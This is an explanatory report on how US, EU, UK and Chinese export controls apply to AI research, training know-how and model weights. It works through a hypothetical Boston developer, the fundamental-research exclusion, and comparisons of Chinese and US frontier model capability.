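BIS defines development as covering everything before serial production, including design research. Early research on a new chip is therefore already development, whether a company or a university does it, so turning into development can't be what makes research controlled.

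The definition of "development" helps to determine what information is for, and therefore whether it is technology and which entry on the control list might cover it. The fundamental research exclusion depends instead on whether the researchers are free to publish, so an open university project on chip design can be both development and fundamental research. In that case, its results are outside the EAR.

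Secret work can also fall outside the EAR without being fundamental research. The regulations define basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to reach a practical goal. If a company proves a general theorem about how neural networks learn and keeps it secret, the theorem may not be necessary for developing or using any particular item, in which case it would not be technology under the regulations.

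| Information | Researchers free to publish | Company keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Design of an advanced chip | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR and on the control list |
| Method for training a language model | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR, normally as EAR99 |
| General theorem about learning | Outside the EAR | Probably outside the EAR |

The reference to serial production fits AI poorly, because a carmaker develops a car and then builds thousands of them, while an AI developer trains a model once and then copies a file. One could treat training as development and copying as production, but BIS has not addressed this. The distinction matters little, because information necessary for either stage counts as "technology."

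### When training know-how needs a licence

Under the regulations, technology can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains that a company needs a licence to release technology to a foreign employee only if it would need one to export that technology to the employee's home country. Ordinary training know-how is EAR99, so a developer needs a licence to share it mainly in the same cases as for closed weights: a listed recipient, an embargoed country, a forbidden end use, or a letter from BIS.

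Many developers now help design their own chips and servers, and unpublished designs for these can be on the control list. The data centre rule of November 2026 also covers technology associated with advanced chips, so a company could need a licence to give server designs to a foreign data centre that will supply Chinese customers above the threshold. The rule seems unlikely to cover a recipe for training a model, because the recipe is about the model rather than the chip.

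BIS enforces the deemed export rule when companies share listed technology with their own foreign employees. In 2014 Intevac, a California equipment maker, paid $115,000 to settle charges that included giving a Russian employee access to controlled technology.

For most training know-how, the exclusion now matters mainly when the recipient is on the Entity List. An author needs no licence to discuss her published paper with a professor at a listed Chinese university. But if the university's entry covers everything subject to the EAR, her company needs a licence before she emails him the settings it left out of the paper.

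### One project from seminar to product

Marram, a hypothetical company in Boston, has an open research group and a product group. The open group may publish anything it finds after a review for patent issues and for secrets that Marram supplied. The product group needs approval to publish. Lin, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, starts in the open group. The work is civilian, and Marram's training software is not on the control list.

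At a seminar, one of Lin's colleagues suggests that a model would need less data if it saw simple documents before complicated ones. The idea comes out of research that the group is free to publish, so it is excluded from the EAR, and both Lin and a visitor from a university in Shanghai can hear it. But any details the speaker gives of how Marram trained its current product are subject to the EAR. Marram could not rely on the exclusion for teaching, because a company's own courses do not count as academic instruction.

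The group then tests the idea by training small models on 64 chips. The new code, the logs and the small models' weights are excluded from the EAR because the group is free to publish them. The experiments also use Marram's private training library, which existed before the project and remains subject to the EAR. Lin needs no licence for the new material or the library, but Marram would be wise to store them separately because it can send the new code, but not the library, to a listed university without a licence.

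When the paper is ready, Marram's managers decide to withhold a formula for ordering the data of very large models. The formula becomes subject to the EAR that day. Lin heard about it two months earlier, but that conversation does not become a violation. Marram publishes the rest of the paper, along with the code and small models, so Lin can present them at a conference in Beijing.

Marram then gives the method to the product group, which uses it to train a large model on 20,000 chips. Nobody in this group is free to publish, so the code, logs and failed attempts are subject to the EAR as soon as they are created, as are the weights if they count as technology or software. The method described in the paper remains published, even though Marram now uses it in a secret project. Lin moves to the product group and can work on everything, because all of it is EAR99. A new control list entry for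 weights could immediately restrict Lin's access unless BIS exempted foreign staff. A letter like the one that covered Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026 could also do so.

In post-training, the team then adjusts the model using people's ratings of its answers and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Marram sends rating instructions to a contractor in Manila, which may be an export of technology but needs no licence. The safety team finds a better way to teach refusals and gets approval to publish it. The method is then excluded from the controls, but the exclusion does not cover the weights it helped to produce.

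Testing during this stage can create an export-control problem that the training run did not. Marram's testers ask the model for help with cyberattacks and weapons, and store its answers in a test log. Under current export law, if an answer contains unpublished technology that the control list covers, Lin may need a licence to read it, although she needs none to copy the entire model.

Finally, Marram sells access to the model and puts a copy of the weights on its own servers in Frankfurt. Sending the weights to Germany is an export but needs no licence. If Marram lets a bank run the model on the bank's computers under a contract that forbids sharing, the weights are still unpublished. The EAR would stop applying to them only if Marram released them to the public.

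The table assumes that weights count as technology or software. "Subject" means subject to the EAR as EAR99.

| Stage | Code | Know-how | Weights | What Lin may see without a licence | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | None yet | Excluded | None yet | Everything | A rule that staff need approval to publish |
| Small experiments | New code excluded, private library subject | Excluded | Excluded | Everything | Using secret designs for a listed chip |
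| Paper | Posted code published | Paper published, withheld formula subject | Posted weights published | Everything | A decision to publish the formula |
| Large training run | Subject | Subject, except the published method | Subject | Everything | A new list entry or a letter from BIS |
| Post-training | Subject | Subject, except what Marram clears for publication | Subject | Everything except listed technology in test results | Evidence that those results were already public |
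| Product | Subject | Subject, except published methods | Subject | The same as in post-training | Public release of the weights |

### When a company changes its plans

Many developers publish a method but keep the weights private. The EAR apply to each separately. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about its language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, saying that people might misuse the larger ones. It released the others in stages, ending with the largest in November. Under section 734.8, the paper and the smallest model were outside the EAR from February, while the largest model's weights were at least arguably subject to the EAR until OpenAI decided to release them.

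The exclusion can begin before the release, as in BIS's example of the laser scientist whose company had already cleared her results. Suppose Marram's board decides on 1 March to release its weights on 1 April. If staff are free to share the weights in the meantime, they can do so without regard to the EAR. If they must keep the weights secret until 1 April, the restriction has not ended and the weights remain subject to the EAR.

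The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI. If the embargo is meant to keep DeepMind ahead of competitors, the results are subject to the EAR during those six months and can qualify as fundamental research afterwards. Even during the embargo, DeepMind researchers would not need a licence to discuss the results with most foreign colleagues.

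A company may also take over work that began at a university. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company formed by three University of Toronto researchers who had recently published AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition. The purchase could not undo the paper's publication, but a buyer can decide to keep unpublished notebooks, code and weights private, and from then on the EAR applies to any within its scope.

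Such a takeover is harder to classify if some of the researchers stay at the university, keep their copies and remain free to publish, while the company treats identical files as trade secrets. Note 2 does not address this case. The better reading is that the university's researchers keep the exclusion until they accept a restriction, because they did not decide to withhold anything. Any secrets the company sends them later are inputs, which the exclusion does not cover.

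### Overseas research offices

Opening an office abroad turns ordinary internal messages into exports. If Marram's Boston staff send the withheld formula to their London office, they export it to Britain. If a London manager then explains it to a Chinese employee there, this counts as a "deemed reexport" to China under the EAR. Neither step needs a licence, because the formula is EAR99.

The rules for listed technology are more complicated. Suppose Marram also designs a chip, and the design needs a licence to go to China but not to Britain. Section 734.20 lets an office abroad share such technology with permanent, regular employees from a group of close US allies, as long as they hold no other nationality and stay within those countries or the United States. The office can also share it with other permanent employees, including Chinese citizens, if it has effective procedures against diversion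 and meets one of six further tests.

Under one of these tests, the office must have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen her for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries. If she has such contacts, BIS presumes that she poses a risk of diversion. The office must keep the screening records for five years or for as long as she works there, whichever is longer.

The provision covers only releases by organisations outside the United States. If the London office met the conditions, it could show a Chinese engineer the chip design without a licence, while Marram's Boston headquarters would need a licence to show her the same file. This gives American companies some reason to place sensitive work abroad, even though the rule is meant to protect American technology.

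Research that begins abroad may not be subject to the EAR. If Marram's British staff develop a method in London from their own ideas, it is not of US origin. Mixing in Marram's EAR99 know-how would not usually make it subject to the EAR, because only US technology that would itself need a licence for the destination counts towards the 10 and 25 per cent thresholds. But when the staff email the method to Boston, the copy there is in the United States and so is subject to the EAR, unless an exclusion applies. Sending that copy back to London is an export.

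Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. In 2015 its researchers published ResNet, a neural network design that developers across the world adopted. The EAR do not restrict published work of this kind, wherever the researchers work. The New York Times reported in January 2024, in *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China*, that the company had restricted some subjects at the laboratory, such as quantum computing and facial recognition, and barred work with universities linked to the Chinese military. These limits went beyond a general duty to seek licences, which suggests that a company may avoid some exchanges for political or security reasons even when the law allows them.

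### Joint projects with foreign companies

When two companies work together, their contract largely determines whether the results are excluded. If Marram and a German car maker agree that either may publish everything, including what each brings to the project, their exchanges can fall outside the EAR. BIS reached that conclusion about a company working with a university, but its reasoning depends on freedom to publish, not on the partner being a university. If either company can veto publication, the affected results are subject to the EAR.

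Marram still needs no licence to share EAR99 know-how with an ordinary German partner. But it needs to know where the information will go next, because the car maker might pass it to a supplier on the Entity List, and that reexport would need a licence. A contract should therefore specify which information is restricted and who checks later recipients.

A partner's legal status can change during a project. In 2016 the American chip company AMD licensed processor designs to joint ventures in China. AMD has said the Commerce Department told it beforehand that the technology was not restricted. In June 2019 BIS put the ventures on the Entity List, so AMD needed a licence for any further transfer subject to the EAR. The Chinese partners kept the knowledge they had already gained. A joint project on model training would face the same risk today, because its know-how can be exported without a licence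 only while the partner stays off the list.

A separate exclusion lets companies discuss technical standards with listed firms. BIS does not apply the EAR to EAR99 technology released for work on a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. Marram's engineers could explain an unpublished way of measuring a model's reliability to a listed company's engineers in a standards committee. The exclusion would not let them privately teach those engineers how to train models under the pretext of committee work.

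### How much companies still publish

The exclusion covers less of frontier AI when developers publish less. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design that most language models use. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons.

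*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, measures openness more broadly by scoring companies on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may have come from the researchers revising their questions and adding companies. The index measures disclosure about released products, not the share of research that companies publish. Outsiders cannot measure that share directly because they cannot count the papers that companies never submit.

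Some developers remain much more open. DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024, with a report on its design and training. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 but did not release their training data. Companies also publish a lot about safety and how models work internally, where secrecy brings them less commercial advantage.

On this evidence, much of what developers know about training their best models is probably subject to the EAR. The companies hardly notice this because the knowledge is classified as EAR99. If BIS put training methods on the control list, the exclusion would protect a university's open project but rather little of the work inside the leading companies.

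Secrecy at some companies could also weaken the exclusion for those that still publish. Section 734.8 covers only research whose results are ordinarily published. If most developers stopped publishing about large training runs, BIS could argue that research in this area no longer qualified. That reading would be harsh, because it would penalise a company for its competitors' secrecy. In its own answers, BIS gives more weight to whether the particular researchers intend to publish and are free to do so.

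### Whether companies can game a rule about intention

A company could try to abuse the rule by announcing that it intends to publish a project, sharing the results for a year with a partner on the Entity List, and then deciding to keep them secret. Because the decision is not retroactive, the earlier exchanges would look lawful. In 2016 a commenter warned BIS about "intentional abuse" of the related definition of published material.

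The scheme is harder to carry out than it sounds, because contracts, internal policies and approval systems show whether staff were really free to publish. If Marram's researchers needed a vice-president's signature throughout the year, they were never free to publish, whatever Marram announced. A laboratory that has called ten projects open and published none would also struggle to show that its results are ordinarily published.

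Trade secret law also works against the scheme. To sue someone for stealing a secret, an American company must show that it took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Marram would therefore have to claim that it had guarded the formula carefully, which would contradict its claim in another court that its staff could publish the formula at any time.

These replies don't fully answer the worry about audits. BIS does not see most conversations inside a company, and nobody needs to file anything to use the exclusion. A company can also avoid deciding whether to publish. If a team with permission to publish leaves a valuable result unpublished for two years, it is hard to tell whether the team forgot it, was too busy or withheld it on purpose. BIS has set no deadline after which an unpublished result loses the exclusion.

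A rule based only on the content of information would be easier to audit in some cases, but BIS would have to describe dangerous research before anyone had done it. Some foreign authorities give more weight to how close the work is to a product, which is hard to measure. The present rule's weakness does limited damage for EAR99 know-how because most recipients need no licence anyway. It would do more if BIS listed training methods, since an undisclosed change of plan could then hide a transfer that needed a licence.

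### The records a company would keep

Exporters must generally keep records of transactions that are subject to the EAR for five years. A company may therefore have no legal duty to document why a project was excluded, but it would still want the evidence if BIS questioned an exchange years later.

Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020), written for a federal research laboratory, is a useful model for the start of a project. Its first questions are whether researchers intend to publish without restriction and whether their funding comes from a military body, an intelligence agency or a defence contractor. Later questions cover confidential information, non-disclosure agreements, unpublished inventions and limits on foreign nationals. A company could ask each new team the same questions, and repeat them when the funding or partners change.

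For a project like Marram's, the file would also need:

- the publication policy in force when the work began
- a list of secret code, data and designs that the team brought in
- dated decisions to withhold or release a result, with a precise description of it
- the classification of anything withheld and the reasons for it
- a record of who received listed technology, and where

The note's date and description matter most. Without a date, Marram could not show that Lin heard about the formula before the managers withheld it. If the note described the confidential material only as "scaling results", nobody could tell afterwards which parts of the project had lost the exclusion.

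Recording citizenship also carries a risk, because US immigration law restricts discrimination by citizenship in hiring. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks had placed unnecessary demands on non-citizens, including permanent residents, who are not foreign persons under the EAR. A developer should therefore separate export checks from checks on a new employee's right to work, and ask about nationality only where the technology makes it relevant.

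A company can ask BIS to classify an item or give an advisory opinion on licence requirements, but under section 734.3(d) exporters may not rely on either as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. An EAR99 classification of Marram's formula would help the company identify which licence rules to check if the formula is subject to the EAR, but it would not settle whether the formula was still fundamental research on the day Lin heard about it.

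## Where the European Union, the United Kingdom and China draw the line

Marram's London office has to follow both British export law and the EAR, which can treat the same experiment differently. The US exclusion depends mainly on whether researchers are free to publish. British and EU authorities look at the purpose of the research, while China's ministries look mainly at whether the technology is already public.

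### The control list that Western countries share

Many of the definitions in US, British and EU law come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states to control exports of weapons and dual-use items (civilian items with military uses). Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Russia and nearly every EU country, but not China. Since 1996 they have kept a common control list, which each government applies through its own law.

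A general note to the list excludes information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. As in the EAR, basic research means work done "principally" to gain new knowledge rather than to achieve a specific practical aim. This definition is the main protection for unpublished research in Britain and the EU. American researchers seldom need it because their exclusion is much broader.

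The list has long had an entry for "neural computers", but the entry describes hardware that can adjust the connections between its own components. A trained model stored as a file does not fit that description.

A new entry needs the agreement of every member, and Russia has blocked many proposals since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several members have responded by adopting matching national controls. Britain did this for quantum computers and some chip technology in April 2024, and the United States followed in September.

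Model weights would be a difficult case even without Russia. When members consider a new item, they are supposed to ask whether countries outside the arrangement can supply it, and whether members can control its export effectively and describe it clearly and objectively. Chinese developers already publish strong models, and anyone can copy a file. A threshold based on training compute would be clear but would soon be out of date.

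The members have struggled to write software controls before. In 2013 they added controls on "intrusion software", and security researchers complained that the wording covered ordinary discussion of software flaws. The members did not agree on exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks until 2017. If an AI entry took four years to correct, the models it described would probably be obsolete by then.

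### The EU regulation

The European Union controls dual-use exports under Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021 (European Union, 2021). Annex I lists the controlled items, and exporters apply to their own country's authorities for authorisation. Items outside the annex normally need no authorisation, so the EU has no equivalent of EAR99.

The Commission updates Annex I regularly. In September 2025 it announced new entries for quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, but mentioned none for AI models or weights. A company that exports weights should still check the current annex and its national rules. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, member states may require authorisation for unlisted items on public security grounds, including terrorism and human rights.

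Under the regulation, a company exports software or technology by sending it outside the EU electronically or making it available there. If weights are software or technology, a Paris developer exports them by copying them to a server in Singapore. The regulation's preamble recommends general licences or common interpretations to reduce the paperwork for sending technology to a cloud. A customer in Singapore who only puts questions to a model in Paris receives no copy of the model, so the EU definition, like the American one, fits remote access poorly.

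The EU has no general deemed export rule. A laboratory in Paris can explain listed technology to a Chinese employee who lives in France without exporting it. The regulation does cover some technical assistance to residents of other countries who are temporarily in the EU, but only if the assistance relates to listed items and to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

Article 4, the regulation's catch-all, applies to unlisted items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. "Military end use" mainly means building the item into military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment. It would include a model that steers a drone, but probably not one that drafts an army's travel orders.

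The exporter needs authorisation if the authorities tell it that Article 4 applies. An exporter that already knows of a use covered by Article 4 must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. It is doubtful whether the military part of Article 4 covers China. The regulation recognises an embargo only if it rests on certain formal decisions, and EU leaders announced the one on China in a political declaration in 1989.

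One notable court case has tested the exclusion for basic research. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send a paper on bird flu to the American journal *Science*. He had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier obtained the licence but challenged the requirement, arguing that the work was basic research.

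In 2013, a Dutch court ruled that the virologist Ron Fouchier needed an export licence to submit his H5N1 bird flu paper to a foreign journal, partly because it considered making the virus transmissible a practical goal. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the case left no precedent. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has taken the position that submissions to foreign journals don't need a licence, as long as the author intends to publish.

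Much AI research would not count as basic research under the Dutch court's reasoning. A group that studies why networks suddenly learn to add is trying to understand a phenomenon, but one that changes the training method so that they learn sooner has a practical goal, even if it publishes everything. A developer could argue that a general-purpose model has no *specific* practical aim because it can do so many things, but an authority would probably answer that the developer is building a product to sell.

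The European Commission (2021) issued guidance for research organisations in September 2021, with one section for managers and another for researchers. The researchers' section describes fields and situations in which research can trigger controls. The guidance encourages organisations to set up a compliance programme, with staff training, checks on projects and partners, and good records. It is not binding. The Commission wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so AI laboratories have to work out for themselves how its general advice applies to training runs.

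### British guidance and technology readiness levels

Britain kept the same definitions after leaving the EU. The government's Export Control Joint Unit explains them to universities in *Export controls applying to academic research*. The guidance describes basic research more strictly than the shared definition does, because it requires researchers to work "solely" for new knowledge. It also requires that they not be trying to solve a specific technical problem.

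The guidance suggests using technology readiness levels (TRLs) to decide whether research is basic. NASA developed the scale to judge whether a technology was ready for a space mission. It runs from 1, where scientists have observed a basic principle, to 9, where a system works in normal use. At level 3, researchers have shown experimentally that an idea can work, and at level 4 they have tested it in a laboratory. Work at about levels 1 to 3 is more likely to be basic research.

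Suppose a university group in Leeds studies why a language model forgets old skills when it learns new ones. The group finds a training method that reduces the problem and uses it to build an assistant for hospitals. It is free to publish at every stage. The table compares the British exemption for basic research with the US exclusion, on the assumption that both countries have put the training method on their export control lists.

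| Step | Likely TRL | Basic research in Britain? | Excluded in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how small networks forget | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Propose a method to reduce forgetting and test it on small models | 2 to 3 | Arguable | Yes |
| Train a large model with the method | 4 to 5 | Probably not | Yes |
| Try out the assistant in one hospital | 6 to 7 | No | Yes |
| Run it every day in many hospitals | 9 | No | Doubtful, because this is hardly research |

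The second step's low TRL counts in favour of the exemption, but the group is trying to solve a specific technical problem, which counts against it. The guidance treats a plan to publish only in a peer-reviewed journal as another sign of basic research, but not as a separate exemption.

The scale is also hard to apply to AI because a model can pass through several levels without changing. The weights from the third step may be part of an experiment and then, within the same week, part of a hospital product. An aircraft engine usually takes years and several prototypes to advance through the same levels.

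If the method were listed, the Leeds group might need a licence to email its unpublished results from the third step to a colleague in Toronto, while a group in Boston would not. The same applies to peer review, because the British guidance requires a licence to send controlled research abroad to a journal. The requirement ends once the work is public. On this reasoning, a British developer might also need a licence to upload listed weights to a foreign website for the first time.

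British law is less strict about sharing technology with people inside the country. The guidance confirms that Britain has no deemed exports, so the Leeds group could show the method to a Chinese student in its own laboratory without an export licence, even if it planned to keep the method secret. The student might need a certificate from a separate government scheme before studying certain subjects. However, *Export controls*, a guide from Northern Ireland's official business advice service, explains that the British controls on weapons of mass destruction also cover transfers of software and technology within the country.

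The purpose test can also protect secret work. In Britain, if a company carried out only the first step and kept the findings to itself, those findings could still count as basic research.

Universities often apply a stricter rule than the government. The University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* counts research as basic only if it is at TRL 1 to 3, has no links to industry, and has no partner who claims the intellectual property or sets conditions on publication. A confidentiality agreement with an AI developer would rule out the exemption at Warwick, though the government's guidance contains no such rule. The university has reason to be cautious, because breaching export controls is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years.

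Most training methods will raise none of these questions unless a government lists them, but end-use controls can apply to unlisted technology. The University of Cambridge's *Guidance for technology and software controls* (2025) warns that a licence is likely to be necessary if the sender knows the recipient intends a military use in a country under an arms embargo. Suspicion is enough if the use involves weapons of mass destruction. Britain has included China in its military end-use control since 2022, so a British laboratory must be more careful with a Chinese military partner than the EU rule clearly requires. The exemption for basic research does not remove these controls.

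### China's catalogue

Chinese law counts it as an export when a company moves technology out of the country through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Two ministries keep a catalogue of controlled technologies. The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists technologies that may not leave China and a much longer set of restricted ones. Exporters need a licence for restricted technology. They can export unlisted technology freely, but must register the contract.

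In August 2020, the ministries added several AI technologies to the restricted part, including speech recognition and "personalised information push services", or recommendation algorithms. At the time, President Trump was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. The new entry meant ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to include the app's recommendation algorithm in the sale. BIS, by contrast, exempts commercial recommender systems from its data centre rule.

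On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed a much larger addition, listing 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The additions to China's prohibited list would include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministries would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but would only restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. A general-purpose model may be able to do both, so its developer would have to work out which entry applied.

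The restricted list would also include models with more than 2 trillion parameters, as the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reported in *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies*. Few open models are that large. LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released on 30 June, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the consultancy Trivium China (2026).

A parameter threshold is easier to check than the US threshold of 10^26 training operations, because anyone with the weights can count them. But it is a poor measure of the work that went into a model. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 2.1 trillion weights but uses 100 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

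6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

The model would exceed the proposed Chinese threshold with about an eighth of the operations set by the old US threshold. A developer could also stay below the Chinese threshold by training a smaller model for longer.

### What the proposal means for open-weight developers

The proposal treats remote access and publication very differently from the letter that restricted Fable 5. In a statement published with the announcement, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) explained that the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. Selling access to a restricted model over the internet would not count as moving it out of the country. The table applies the ministry's explanation to a model on the restricted list.

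| What the Chinese developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a programming interface, website or app | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export, normally with an ordinary licence |
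| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The second row is surprising, because a model that runs on a user's phone has to store its weights there. The ministry apparently cares less about a small version than about the full model.

The main change for open-weight developers is that they would need a licence for a new release of a restricted model. The ministry describes automatic licensing as nearly immediate, but a Chinese developer would still have to apply before publishing, while an American developer can publish without asking BIS. A government that grants every application today could later refuse some without writing a new rule on open models. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is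 showing it could cut off open models, though it is not doing so.

Some evidence suggests Beijing will keep approving releases for now. Chinese models have won users abroad because they are cheap and open. President Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing in a July speech, though Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that he also called for security and control. The same month, Reuters reported that officials had talked to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms that the October proposal does not restrict such access.

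Some obligations took effect before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of one of the 40 technologies abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, and the duty to register also applies to transfers already in progress. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to an account linked to state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

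The proposal protects researchers less than the US exclusion does. It exempts published papers and open-source releases, but a plan to publish does not exempt work. The ministry offers automatic licences for joint research that uses resources abroad, for work on international standards, and for having chips made in foreign factories. A laboratory in Beijing could therefore discuss a listed method with a partner in Paris before publication, but only after getting a licence.

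### Meta's purchase of Manus

The Manus case shows that Beijing may also act when a company moves abroad and changes owners. Manus is an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the start-up in December for about $2 billion.

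In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with the rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. Beijing blocked the deal in the spring on national security grounds. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, as Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data users had created since the purchase, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

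Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* reports that the order came from the National Development and Reform Commission, which leads China's security reviews of foreign investment. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep the technology catalogue. Beijing may therefore have objected to the buyer rather than to the export of any particular technology, and the outcome does not establish that AI agents were already on the catalogue.

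If the catalogue mattered, the most important transfer may have been the earlier one, when the start-up moved its work from China to Singapore. The company could change its place of registration, but not where its engineers had written the code. The October announcement deals more directly with the later stage by requiring a start-up with listed technology in China to register before a foreign company takes control of that technology.

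### The four systems compared

The table covers civilian technology and leaves out end-use controls and sanctions, which can apply to unlisted items. China's entries for large models describe proposals.

| System | Are models on the control list? | Does it cover remote access? | Which research is excluded? | Does the kind of institution matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (EAR) | Not since November 2026 | Not generally, but chips for some foreign data centres need a licence | Research that the researchers intend and are free to publish | No, though accredited US universities benefit from a presumption |
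| European Union | The additions announced in September 2025 did not mention any | Not clearly, if the user receives no software or controlled technology | Basic research without a specific practical aim | No |
| United Kingdom | Not among the quantum and chip technologies added in April 2024 | Not clearly, though controls can apply to work in the cloud | Basic research, usually at about TRL 1 to 3 | Not in the definition, but some universities rule out projects with industry links |
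| China | Proposed for some, including those above 2 trillion parameters | No, according to the ministry | Technology that is already public | No |

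## Arguments for widening or narrowing the controls

US export law now restricts advanced chips fairly tightly but, unless BIS sends a letter, leaves developers mostly free to share weights, training methods and access to their models. The case for extending the controls further into model development depends on three premises: frontier models have military value, foreign rivals lack something that the United States can withhold, and the controls do withhold it.

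### Whether frontier models have military value

The clearest public evidence comes from hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and two of them completed the whole attack, one in six of its ten attempts and the other in seven. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, the best US models gained full control in 20 cases on average.

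The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that a model could attack poorly defended networks with little human help, which an intelligence service would find useful, but not that it could break into a well-guarded military network.

The US government's behaviour supports the same conclusion. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the government wants to use AI for all lawful purposes, including warfare, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how its models are used.

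It is less clear how much a military gains from having the newest model rather than last year's. An army that wants help with translation or logistics could probably manage with an older open-weight model. A lead of a few months matters more in hacking, because an attacker can exploit a flaw only until someone fixes it.

### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch also found an average gap between open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and closed ones of three months in its October 2025 analysis and four months in its figures for the period since January 2026.

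CAISI (2026) found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and treated the models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, which CAISI estimated from the pattern of right and wrong answers using this formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted each model's ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the US frontier.

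The size of the gap depends heavily on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 46% |
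| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32%, partly estimated |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model matched US models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, but it belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, supports CAISI's view that the choice of test matters, finding that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

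Other measures show hardly any gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the US lead over China has "effectively closed". It cites Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 and Alibaba's had 1,449, so users would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 per cent of the time. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent. If that figure also comes from ratings like Arena's, the percentage means little, because the zero point on such a scale is arbitrary.

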